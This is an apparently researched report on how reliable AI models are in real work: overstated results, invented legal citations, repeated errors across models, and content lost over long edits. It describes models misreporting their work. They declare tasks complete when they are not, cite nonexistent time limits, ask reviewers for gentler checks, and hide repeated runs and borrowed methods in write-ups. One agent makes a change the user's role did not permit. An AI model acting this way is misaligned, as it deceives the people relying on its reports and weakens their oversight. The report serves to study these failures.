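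Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, used Claude to write a physics paper and asked for a plot with a band showing the uncertainty from three sources. Claude dropped one source on the grounds that it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve. Schwartz had already asked it to check for mistakes until it stopped finding any.

### What instructions and reviewers fixed

Greenblatt first prompted the model to work thoroughly and to overcome its tendency to stop early, but it often did not follow these instructions. A checklist to complete before finishing helped somewhat. Requiring the model to have a second copy of itself review the work helped more, but when the reviewer found something missing, the model sometimes gave nonexistent time constraints as an excuse.

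He then added software that kept the agent from ending its work until it wrote a set sentence stating that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. Sometimes the model wrote the sentence when it was false. He found other loopholes one at a time. The model could use a budget or any hint of urgency in the instructions as an excuse to stop. If he told it to deal with every problem, it would document some as future work, so he had to insist that it fix them.

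Some of this effort did not help with the next model. Greenblatt thinks the thorough checklist did more harm than good with Opus 4.6, because the model spent too long on its steps. Without the checklist, the model skipped parts of the task. He knows of no prompt that reliably produces something in between, so he shortened the checklist and moved more of the checking into the software around the model. That software now has another AI review the work, and often starts a new AI agent on whatever is missing.

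The reviewers have weaknesses too. When a worker agent writes the reviewer's instructions, it sometimes asks for a much gentler review. Reviewers also accept misleading write-ups, occasionally even when their instructions describe the exact kind of cheating involved. A run that cheats can look better than an honest one, so a reviewer's rating can be a poor guide to how much the agent achieved. Reviewers did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for, but that requires a person to have thought of it first.

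Greenblatt estimates that his combination of prompts, reviewers and other checks resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and about 50% of another. These are one user's impressions, and he doubts that a general-purpose version without his judgement would have worked as well. The set-up also made the work slower and more bloated. The instructions did help, but only together with other checks, and some instructions had to change when the model did.

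In April 2026 he estimated that developers had about a 70% chance of greatly reducing the problem within a year, and about a 45% chance of almost eliminating it. These estimates were for tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. A few days after he published, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, and one commenter found it better at finishing whole tasks.

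### A lab employee's objection

An employee of an AI lab who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" answered Greenblatt in the comments. The employee accepted the examples and now thought such behaviour was more common than they had previously believed, but suspected that Greenblatt's way of working brings it out more than most uses do. The employee objected mainly to what the post left out. In the employee's view, current models do not scheme against their developers, pursue harmful goals from one task to the next, or plan to cover up their mistakes, all of which had seemed possible a few years ago for models this capable. The employee thinks overselling comes from habits learned in training, so it is easier to detect than a deliberate strategy and mainly makes the models less useful on some tasks.

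Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including the point that models generally admit mistakes when asked. He would have expected models that cheat this often to hide it more. But he was less sure that none of them covers up mistakes on purpose, because an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had done so. He also said he had been wrong to predict that companies would not release models with such obvious faults. He had thought training would remove them easily.

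So the two mostly agree that the behaviour happens, but disagree about how alarming it is. The employee later added that they had probably underestimated its importance before reading a draft of the post. Their agreement is more useful than their dispute to someone deciding whether to rely on a model's report of its own work.

### The same behaviour in a controlled test

Greenblatt chose his own examples, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found similar overstatement in an experiment it designed for another purpose. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips and asked them to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a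 model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and excluded gains outside the task. Both models had reported larger gains. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs. The score varies by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs looks good even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

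The write-ups left most of this out. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both described their methods at length and presented them as new, although the methods did little and borrowed from earlier work. As Owen and Bye point out, little in the write-ups was directly untrue, so a reader would have had to know what was missing to notice the problem.

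A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score on the task, but its training data probably included the human method. It based its own method on a partial copy of the human method without disclosing this.

This supports Greenblatt's account in two ways. The models were newer than his and one came from OpenAI, so the behaviour was not limited to two versions of Claude. The result was also a number that the researchers could check, which suggests that a measurable goal does not by itself prevent overstatement. But a few runs on one extremely difficult task do not show how often models overstate what they achieved in ordinary work. Epoch AI also did not compare prompts, so the runs do not show whether a different one would have helped.

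### Invented citations in court

Law probably has the best public record of model errors at work, because judges publish decisions and a false citation is easy to prove. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where a party relied on material that an AI had invented. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October 2026, about two thirds of the cases in the database were from the United States, according to figures that the vendor Vaquill took from it.

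In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. But Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in the database were representing themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer.

In autumn 2026 a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, relied on a nonexistent precedent before the High Court. Two senior judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a guest post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a Guardian report on the case. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may have typed only a search query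 rather than a prompt in the usual sense, which would leave little room for better wording to help. Looking up the case in a law report would have exposed the error.

Courts hold lawyers responsible for checking their filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case over false citations in three filings and ordered them to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued guidance on supervision in June 2026.

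The problem may be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Meanwhile, use was probably rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grew while the number of cases fell, the number of cases per AI-assisted filing probably fell even faster.

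Some of the decline may disappear, because Charlotin adds some decisions to the database late. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from 2025 and earlier, but the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Most of the 254 extra cases must be older decisions that he added afterwards, though a few may date from the last two weeks of that month. The count for autumn 2026 will presumably grow in the same way. Courts also take time to decide, so some of these decisions concern filings written with older models.

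### A refund from Deloitte

Invented references have also turned up in consulting. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney who knew the field, noticed the false references and alerted the press.

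Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee that October and published a corrected version of the report, which disclosed that its staff had used GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, but an outside reader cannot easily tell which parts of such a report a person checked. The errors behind the refund were also ones that someone could look up. If the model had cited real references but weighed the evidence badly, Rudge would have found the error much harder to prove.

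### 802 developers and few signs of trouble

Field evidence from software is more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later undid did not rise.

This is stronger evidence than a collection of complaints, because it counts the changes that went well along with those that went badly. If AI had made the code grossly unreliable, the share of reverted changes should have gone up. This result and Greenblatt's account can both be right, because he expects less trouble in company programming, where tests and colleagues can catch mistakes.

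But reverting is often not the most convenient response to a bad change. A developer who finds a small bug will usually write another change to fix it, and once other code depends on the faulty part, undoing it may break more than it repairs. Reverts also leave out errors that nobody has noticed and errors that reviewers catch before accepting a change, though the latter still take up reviewers' time. If reviewers had to get through twice as many changes in the same hours, they may have missed a larger share of the errors, which would itself keep the share of reverts low.

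When the number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays the same, the number of reverts also doubles. A team that used to make 1,000 changes a month and revert 20 would now make 2,000 and revert 40. The company may well accept that for the extra output, but its customers may run into twice as many faults.

### Why incidents do not add up to an error rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on how often people use the models, how often the output is wrong, and what share of the errors somebody catches and records. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 documents with AI help, 1% contain an invented citation, and courts record 10% of those. That adds 100 incidents to the record. The increase would be the same if 10% of the documents contained an invented citation and courts recorded 1% of those. Charlotin's database contains only the final number and no denominator, so it can't be used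 to work out a rate.

People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Opposing lawyers look up each other's citations and can easily show that a case does not exist. It is harder to notice that the model summarised a real case slightly wrongly or left out an argument it should have made. Incident lists will therefore overrepresent invented facts relative to omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the medical study by Wu and colleagues. Charlotin says the *AI Hallucination Cases* database does not attempt to cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

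Even a recorded case may not involve a model's error. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and could not explain how they had got there, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part. The court removed the citations, referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel, and made no finding about where they came from, so AI may or may not have been involved. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that another tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) avoids this problem by stating that the UK total of 100 includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

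Sometimes the fault lies mainly with the user. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one of them, described in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Copilot may have done exactly what the officer requested, but the Court of Appeal objected to preparing a witness statement this way at all.

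Users also differ in their tasks, tools and skill, which makes their reports hard to compare. Greenblatt gives models tasks at the limit of their abilities and inspects the results closely, so he probably encounters more errors than most people and notices a larger share of them. Some people told him that overselling was less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex, but that it was less competent on vaguely specified tasks. He could not easily compare even Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, because he began giving the models different work around the time Opus 4.6 came out.

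Individual reports are better at showing what can go wrong, and how, than how often it happens. A single case is enough to show that a model can declare a job complete after its own script has failed, or ignore an instruction to be thorough. To learn how often models make such errors, a workplace has to grade their successes too. Epoch AI has done this with tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, marking the models by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, though this figure comes from a single research organisation.

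## Do the same errors return on every attempt and in every model?

Retrying a task or switching models often fails to remove an error. When a model passes a task on some attempts and fails it on others, the failed attempts tend to contain the same mistake, and models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. The evidence is less clear-cut than it appears in its best-known source, mainly because a faulty answer key produces much the same pattern.

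### A thousand private tasks, five attempts each

*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (De la Gueronniere, 2026) is a report from Toloka, a company that tests AI agents and sells test and training data. It covers about 1,000 tasks that Toloka has never put online, so models cannot have learned the answers in training. The tasks are set in seven simulated workplaces, including an airline, a logistics firm, a travel marketplace and a bank's human resources desk. A language model plays the person making the request, and the agent can search the workplace's policy and use tools to read and change its records. When the agent finishes, software compares each field of the database with an expert's answer, and a single wrong field fails the run.

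Toloka tested 18 models, aimed for five attempts per task, and collected 75,172 graded runs. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort did best, passing 52% of tasks on all five attempts. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36%, and three models scored close to zero. Most models scored 11 to 23 points higher when measured on single attempts. Newer models have since done better. Toloka's *Kimi K3 solves the task once. Not five times in a row* reports a score of 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, on a set of 834 tasks.

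### A refund with two labels

In one of the May tasks, a guest complains that a rental advertised with three bedrooms had only two, and the agent has to record the case and pay a refund. GPT-5.5 paid $313 on all five attempts and wrote nearly identical notes. On three attempts it labelled the refund "full", which matched the expert's answer. On the other two it wrote "partial" and failed only because of that field. The model's single-attempt success rate on this task is 60%, but its pass^5 is zero.

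De la Gueronniere calls a task flaky if a model passes it on one to four of five attempts. When GPT and Claude models failed a flaky task at least twice, all the failed runs had the same wrong value in the same field about 74% of the time. Across all 18 models, the figure was 57%. Omissions can also repeat. In a later test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was supposed to open a support case for a bank employee who could not change a tax setting in the self-service system. It opened the case on two of the five attempts, but on the other three it only gave the employee correct advice.

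De la Gueronniere concludes that the model has a fixed misconception about such a task, which retries and majority votes cannot correct. The refund is an odd example, because a vote among the five attempts would have picked the right label. Repeated errors do make voting less reliable, though. When a model is right on 40% of attempts, the right answer gets the most votes if the wrong answers all differ, but loses 60 to 40 if they are identical.

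Some of the repetition also comes from record fields that have only two or three possible values. If a refund can only be full or partial, there is only one wrong label, so any two runs that get it wrong must give the same wrong answer. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a follow-up from June 2026 with 28 models, reports a repetition rate of 74.5% and estimates that independent failures would have produced 32.4%. Fields with so few possible values could still explain part of that gap.

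### The same mistakes from rival companies

When two frontier models from different companies failed the same task in the May study, they made at least one identical error 74% of the time. Their most common error on the task was the same 49% of the time. To estimate how much of this was chance, de la Gueronniere compared the same two models on unrelated tasks from the same workplace, where the rates were 32% and 18%.

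That baseline is probably too low, because two unrelated tasks involve different records and correct values, which gives the models fewer opportunities to make the same mistake. A fairer baseline would be how often two models would give the same wrong value if each picked at random from the wrong values that one task allows. The June follow-up found a similar gap, 71% against 30%.

Models from the same company tend to fail most alike. De la Gueronniere subtracted each model's average agreement with all the others, and all eleven pairs from the same company still agreed more than expected. Some models also failed like those of other companies. Claude Opus 4.7 failed more like the GPT models than like Opus 4.6, and the failures of four Chinese open-weight models matched those of the Claude 4.6 generation about ten points more than their level of ability would predict. The Chinese models may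 have been trained on Claude's output or on similar data, but the test cannot show whether they were, and the comparison includes only two Claude models. Whatever the cause, buying from a second company does not guarantee a different set of mistakes.

Still, models can share many errors without failing all the same tasks. In the July results, all but 10 of the 834 tasks were passed at least once by at least one of the 42 models. When a given model never passed a task, some other model passed it at least once in about 94% of cases. One pass is a weak standard when so many models make five attempts each, but the May study has figures for tasks solved reliably. The best single frontier model in its detailed analysis reliably solved 48% of tasks, and choosing the best of the top six models for each task would have raised this to 69%. Another frontier model could therefore have handled about two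 fifths of the tasks that the best one did not solve reliably, but it is difficult to know in advance which model to choose.

### What upgrades, more reasoning and the policy text changed

De la Gueronniere studied four model upgrades, such as Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The new version reliably passed 16% to 49% of the tasks that the old one had passed on only some attempts, but just 1% to 7% of those the old one had failed on all five. Similarly, Toloka reports that Claude Fable 5 reliably passed 45% of the tasks that Opus 4.8 had passed inconsistently, but only 7% of those it had consistently failed.

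Part of this contrast would appear without any upgrade, because rerunning the old version would turn some flaky tasks into apparent successes. A model that passes a task 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least one of five runs, which makes the task look flaky, and a 59% chance of passing all of the next five. The measure also understates progress on consistent failures, because a task that goes from zero passes to four counts as no improvement. Even so, the figure should be well above 7% if upgrades routinely fixed consistent failures.

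Each upgrade also broke some tasks that the older version had passed every time. These made up between 0.6% and 2.0% of the shared tasks. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort fixed 14 tasks and broke 14 others.

More reasoning changed little. GPT-5.5 had a pass^5 of 50.5% at medium effort, 50.4% at high and 52.3% at maximum. In a task-by-task comparison of two effort settings, 71 tasks failed at the lower setting but passed at the higher one, while 50 did the reverse. On tasks that failed at both settings, the main error was the same 83% of the time. The extra effort presumably helped with some of the 71, but rerunning an unchanged model also turns some failures into passes and some passes into failures.

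Agents could search the policy at any time, but some runs never did. For the same model and task, runs that searched it had a pass rate about 9 percentage points higher. In runs that searched and still failed, 62% of the wrong fields had values that depend on a business rule. All seven frontier models in this analysis marked a blocked shipment as picked up when the right status was "exception".

De la Gueronniere argues from this that retrieval puts the rule in the model's input but does not get the model to apply it. That may well be right, but the agents chose when to search, so the 9 points are not an experimental result. Agents may have been more likely to look up the policy in runs that were already going well. A search can also return the wrong passage, in which case the model never received the rule it broke.

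### Judgement, alarms and reports of success

In failed runs, the agents correctly filled in about 93% of mechanical fields, such as identifiers, amounts and quantities, but about 77% of fields that require a judgement under the policy, such as status, priority or whom to notify. They got judgement fields wrong roughly three times as often. Claude Fable 5 had a wider gap in June, with 96% of mechanical fields and 76% of judgement fields correct.

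The mistakes also tended to understate problems. Where a wrong value was clearly more or less alarming than the right one, 65% of errors were less alarming, for example a lower priority or a missing escalation. For fields meant to alert a person to a problem, the share was 74%, and all 18 models erred more often by doing too little than by doing too much.

One of the supporting figures is weaker evidence of the lean than it appears. When a task required notifying the customer and the agent got that field wrong, it had sent nothing in 86% of cases, but sending nothing is the obvious way to get a required notification wrong. Measuring the lean properly would require knowing how often the tasks called for an alarm and how often they called for none. De la Gueronniere suggests that training models to be helpful and reassuring causes the lean, but the study does not test this. Errors in the other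 direction also occur. On some attempts at a manufacturing task, Kimi K3 checked a user's role, which did not permit a planning change, and made the change anyway.

The agents' own reports did not reliably show whether they had succeeded. For 16 of the 18 models, the rate of claiming success differed by less than five percentage points between passed and failed runs. GPT models claimed success in about 12% of their failed runs, compared with 28% to 45% for most other models, but they also claimed it less often than others when they had succeeded. Models did not take noticeably more steps on tasks they failed. Claude models gave up or handed the task to a person in 6% to 8% of their failures, mostly on tasks that few other models could do, while GPT models did so in 1% or less.

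### How much depends on the answer key

Toloka has a commercial interest in these findings. It offers the benchmarks for sale on its leaderboard page and markets the environments in which a model failed as training data. De la Gueronniere concludes that developers must train these errors away, which also gives them a reason to buy from Toloka. This interest does not make the numbers wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check the expert answers behind them because the tasks are private.

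Some of those answers look doubtful. On 187 tasks, at least 12 models agreed on an answer that is marked wrong in the answer key. Without these tasks, the top scores rise by 12 to 14 points, and GPT-5.5 at maximum effort goes from 49.2% to 62.7% in the six workplaces used for the detailed analysis. Also, an agent at the bank's human resources desk may close a case only after the employee acknowledges the outcome, but the simulated employee does not always do so. Allowing for this fault alone raises the GPT models' scores by 7 to 11 points.

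De la Gueronniere keeps the suspect tasks because agreement among models doesn't prove that they are right. According to the article, its findings about how models fail still hold because Toloka calculates them within each run. This is hard to accept in full. If the key to a task is wrong, a good model that answers correctly will be marked wrong in the same way on every attempt, and so will other good models and better versions of the same model. The detailed analysis covers 60,435 runs, or about 670 tasks at five runs per model, so the 185 suspect tasks make up more than a quarter of the total. Based on the published scores, they also make up nearly half of the tasks that GPT-5.5 failed at least once in five runs.

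This problem could affect some findings more than others. Without the suspect tasks, GPT and Claude models stay at the top of the ranking, and the lean towards calmer values only drops from 65% to 62%. The finding that errors repeat on flaky tasks probably holds too, since a model that sometimes passes must have been able to reach the expert's answer. The figures the problem could affect most are the 74% for errors shared between companies and the 1% to 7% for consistent failures that upgrades fixed. The gap between judgement and mechanical fields may also shrink, because the fault at the bank's desk affects status, the field that agents missed most often.

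Another test suggests that correcting the answer keys would change models' scores more than their consistency. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without those tasks. Accuracy was clearly higher without them, but consistency across five runs did not reliably improve.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

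*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Toloka. The research, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that the longer models reason, the less consistent their errors become.

Researchers can use a method from statistics to measure how consistent a model's errors are. They ask the model the same question many times and average its answers. Bias measures how far this average is from the right answer, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around the average. Error equals bias squared plus variance. The share of error that comes from variance, called error-incoherence, is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 if its errors follow no pattern.

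The table applies the squared-error version to a question with four options, with the right option worth 1 and the others 0.

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Never right, spread evenly over the wrong options | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
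| Right 60% of the time, otherwise spread evenly over the wrong options | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |

The main results use a logarithmic version of this measure, which behaves similarly. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all since replaced, with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge and software repairs. In every setting, variance accounted for a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer.

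Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were less consistent. Raising the reasoning budget made errors more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4, though this effect was smaller. The researchers suggest that random deviations add up over a long chain of steps unless something corrects them, and that a larger budget may give the model more room to backtrack. They did not test either mechanism.

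*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, whereas a long one can support several. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions rather than their length. The split into halves cannot rule this out. Some of the variance in the science and general-knowledge tests must also come from the prompt, since the researchers changed its worked examples between attempts.

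The word "incoherence" also caused confusion. In the comments on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The measure describes the mix of consistent and inconsistent errors, so a model can make far fewer errors and still score as more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

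### The refund, counted both ways

Much of the disagreement with Toloka comes from what each study compares. For software tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each automatic test as passed or failed. If a model passes a test with frequency p, bias squared is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the share of error from variance is p. GPT-5.5 passed the refund task in three of five runs, so by this measure variance accounts for 60% of its error. De la Gueronniere treats the same five runs as evidence of a stable misconception, because both failed runs had the same wrong label.

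Both descriptions are correct. De la Gueronniere compares only failed runs with each other, while Hägele and colleagues compare all runs. Under their method, switching between right and wrong answers counts as variance even if the wrong answer is always the same. The two studies agree on tasks that a model fails every time, which are pure bias by the pass-or-fail measure. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. More attempts should likewise help with Toloka's flaky tasks but not with tasks the model always fails.

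The tasks differ too. A run in Toloka's test takes about nine turns whether or not most models can solve the task, and the result often depends on one decision about a rule. A software repair can take many more steps, any of which can introduce an error. Short policy tasks could plausibly produce repeated errors and long tasks varied ones. Applying both measures to the same tasks would be a good way to test this. Wrong answer keys would not explain the difference, since Hägele and colleagues assume their keys contain no mistakes, and any mistakes would make errors look more systematic in both studies.

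Other results also suggest that some errors recur while others vary between runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes across runs, while the rest always passed or always failed. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the names and numbers in maths problems and found that small models' failures clustered on a few particular values and recurred on repeated sampling. An error that looks random across a set of tasks can therefore be quite predictable for one exact input.

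### Shared errors in larger surveys

Multiple-choice tests are better than databases for measuring shared errors, because the number of possible wrong answers is known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

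Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A plausible explanation is that strong models make fewer careless mistakes, so their remaining errors are more likely to be on questions that mislead other strong models too. Faulty answer keys could add to the effect, as in Toloka's study.

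Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are reasonable, since good recruiters would also agree on who is unsuitable, but if one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model may do the same.

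In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may overstate how often models share errors, because a question that only one model misses would count as perfect agreement if the average includes it. As in Toloka's results, few questions (five) were missed by all the models, but a majority vote still scored below the best single model.

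Models can also fail the same question because they lack information or the question contains an error, rather than because they share a misconception. Of the ten hardest of these legal questions, two asked about a resolution whose text the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data, and one had a misprinted option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

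Another way to measure how much models share errors is to calculate how many independent answers their combined answers are worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the standard formula N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of answers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight answers are worth about 2.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models that grade other models' work and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent graders.

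The correlation is higher among the strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on picking the better of two answers. On one widely used test, the errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. Six frontier models with an average correlation of 0.44 provided less evidence than two independent models would. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate on that test, which made them less reliable as a second opinion.

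## How do errors build up over long pieces of work?

Most of the tests described so far start with correct material. In longer work, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so an unnoticed mistake stays in the document and the next edit builds on it. In an April 2026 study of delegated editing, Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over 20 successive edits to a document. Even the best three lost about a quarter of the content on average, mostly through a few large failures.

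### Making an edit and then undoing it

Long editing jobs are hard to grade because someone normally has to write the correct document for every step. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its reverse, as in the example of the non-profit's ledger. They call each pair a round trip, and the original document serves as the answer key. Ten round trips make a run of 20 edits. Each edit takes place in a new session, where the model sees only the current files and one instruction.

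The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Most sets come with five to ten different round trips. Another round trip for the ledger converts the amounts to euros and back.

The scoring compares meaning, so a model can change the wording or layout without losing marks. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that splits a document into parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. When the researchers also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge, its ratings on the harder comparisons explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because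 the documents looked similar to the originals. A user who skims the result might well make the same mistake.

A model could score well on this test by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified about 94% of them as edits where the tested models had attempted all or part of the instruction. About 17% were only partial attempts, which are easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high. Unclear instructions probably explain little of the damage, because the researchers had already rewritten or removed edits whose wording made a perfect round trip impossible.

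### How much was left after 20 edits

The table shows how much of the original content six of the models preserved. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
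| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

On average, the 19 models lost about half of the content. A short trial can be misleading, because GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were nearly 16 points apart after 20.

Python code was the only field in which most models were reliable, with 17 of the 19 preserving at least 98% of the content. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files and worse on ordinary prose. A company that gets good results with code therefore can't assume that the same model will be as reliable with its reports.

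Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where most of the loss came from altered content.

Models improved quickly on this test. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%. The frontier models of autumn 2026 are newer than any in the study and probably keep more.

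### Larger documents, irrelevant files and tools

The main experiment used documents of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, only a few pages each. To test the effect of length, Laban and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same documents at six lengths. After 20 edits, the model had kept 91.4% of the content in the 1,000-token versions and 59.9% in the 10,000-token versions. The test covered only five fields, and scores after a single round trip did not fall steadily with length, but the gap between short and long documents widened as the edits went on.

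Unnecessary documents had a similar delayed effect. By default, the model also received related documents it didn't need, such as the non-profit's expense policy. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after the first round trip and by 6.3 points after the tenth. Someone who tests a retrieval system only on single requests could easily miss this harm.

Tools did not help either. The four models tested scored about six points lower on average when they used a basic harness that let them read and write files and run Python code than when they wrote out the edited documents directly. GPT-5.4 lost about three points and GPT-4.1 about nine. Scores fell even though the harness listed irrelevant files only by name, so the models could leave them unopened.

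The result may reflect this harness more than tools in general. It had no command for replacing a single passage, so a model had to write a program to do that or write out the whole file again. GPT-5.4 used only file writing in 49% of its edits and only code in 45%, while GPT-4.1 used only code in 10%. Many of the edits also require reading and judgement that a script can't easily provide, such as deciding which category an oddly described expense belongs to.

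### Why the losses don't simply multiply

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after one round trip and 71.5% after ten. The first round trip removed 5.7% of the content, while the last removed less than 1% of what remained. If every round trip had removed 5.7% of what remained, about 56% (0.943^10) would have been left after ten.

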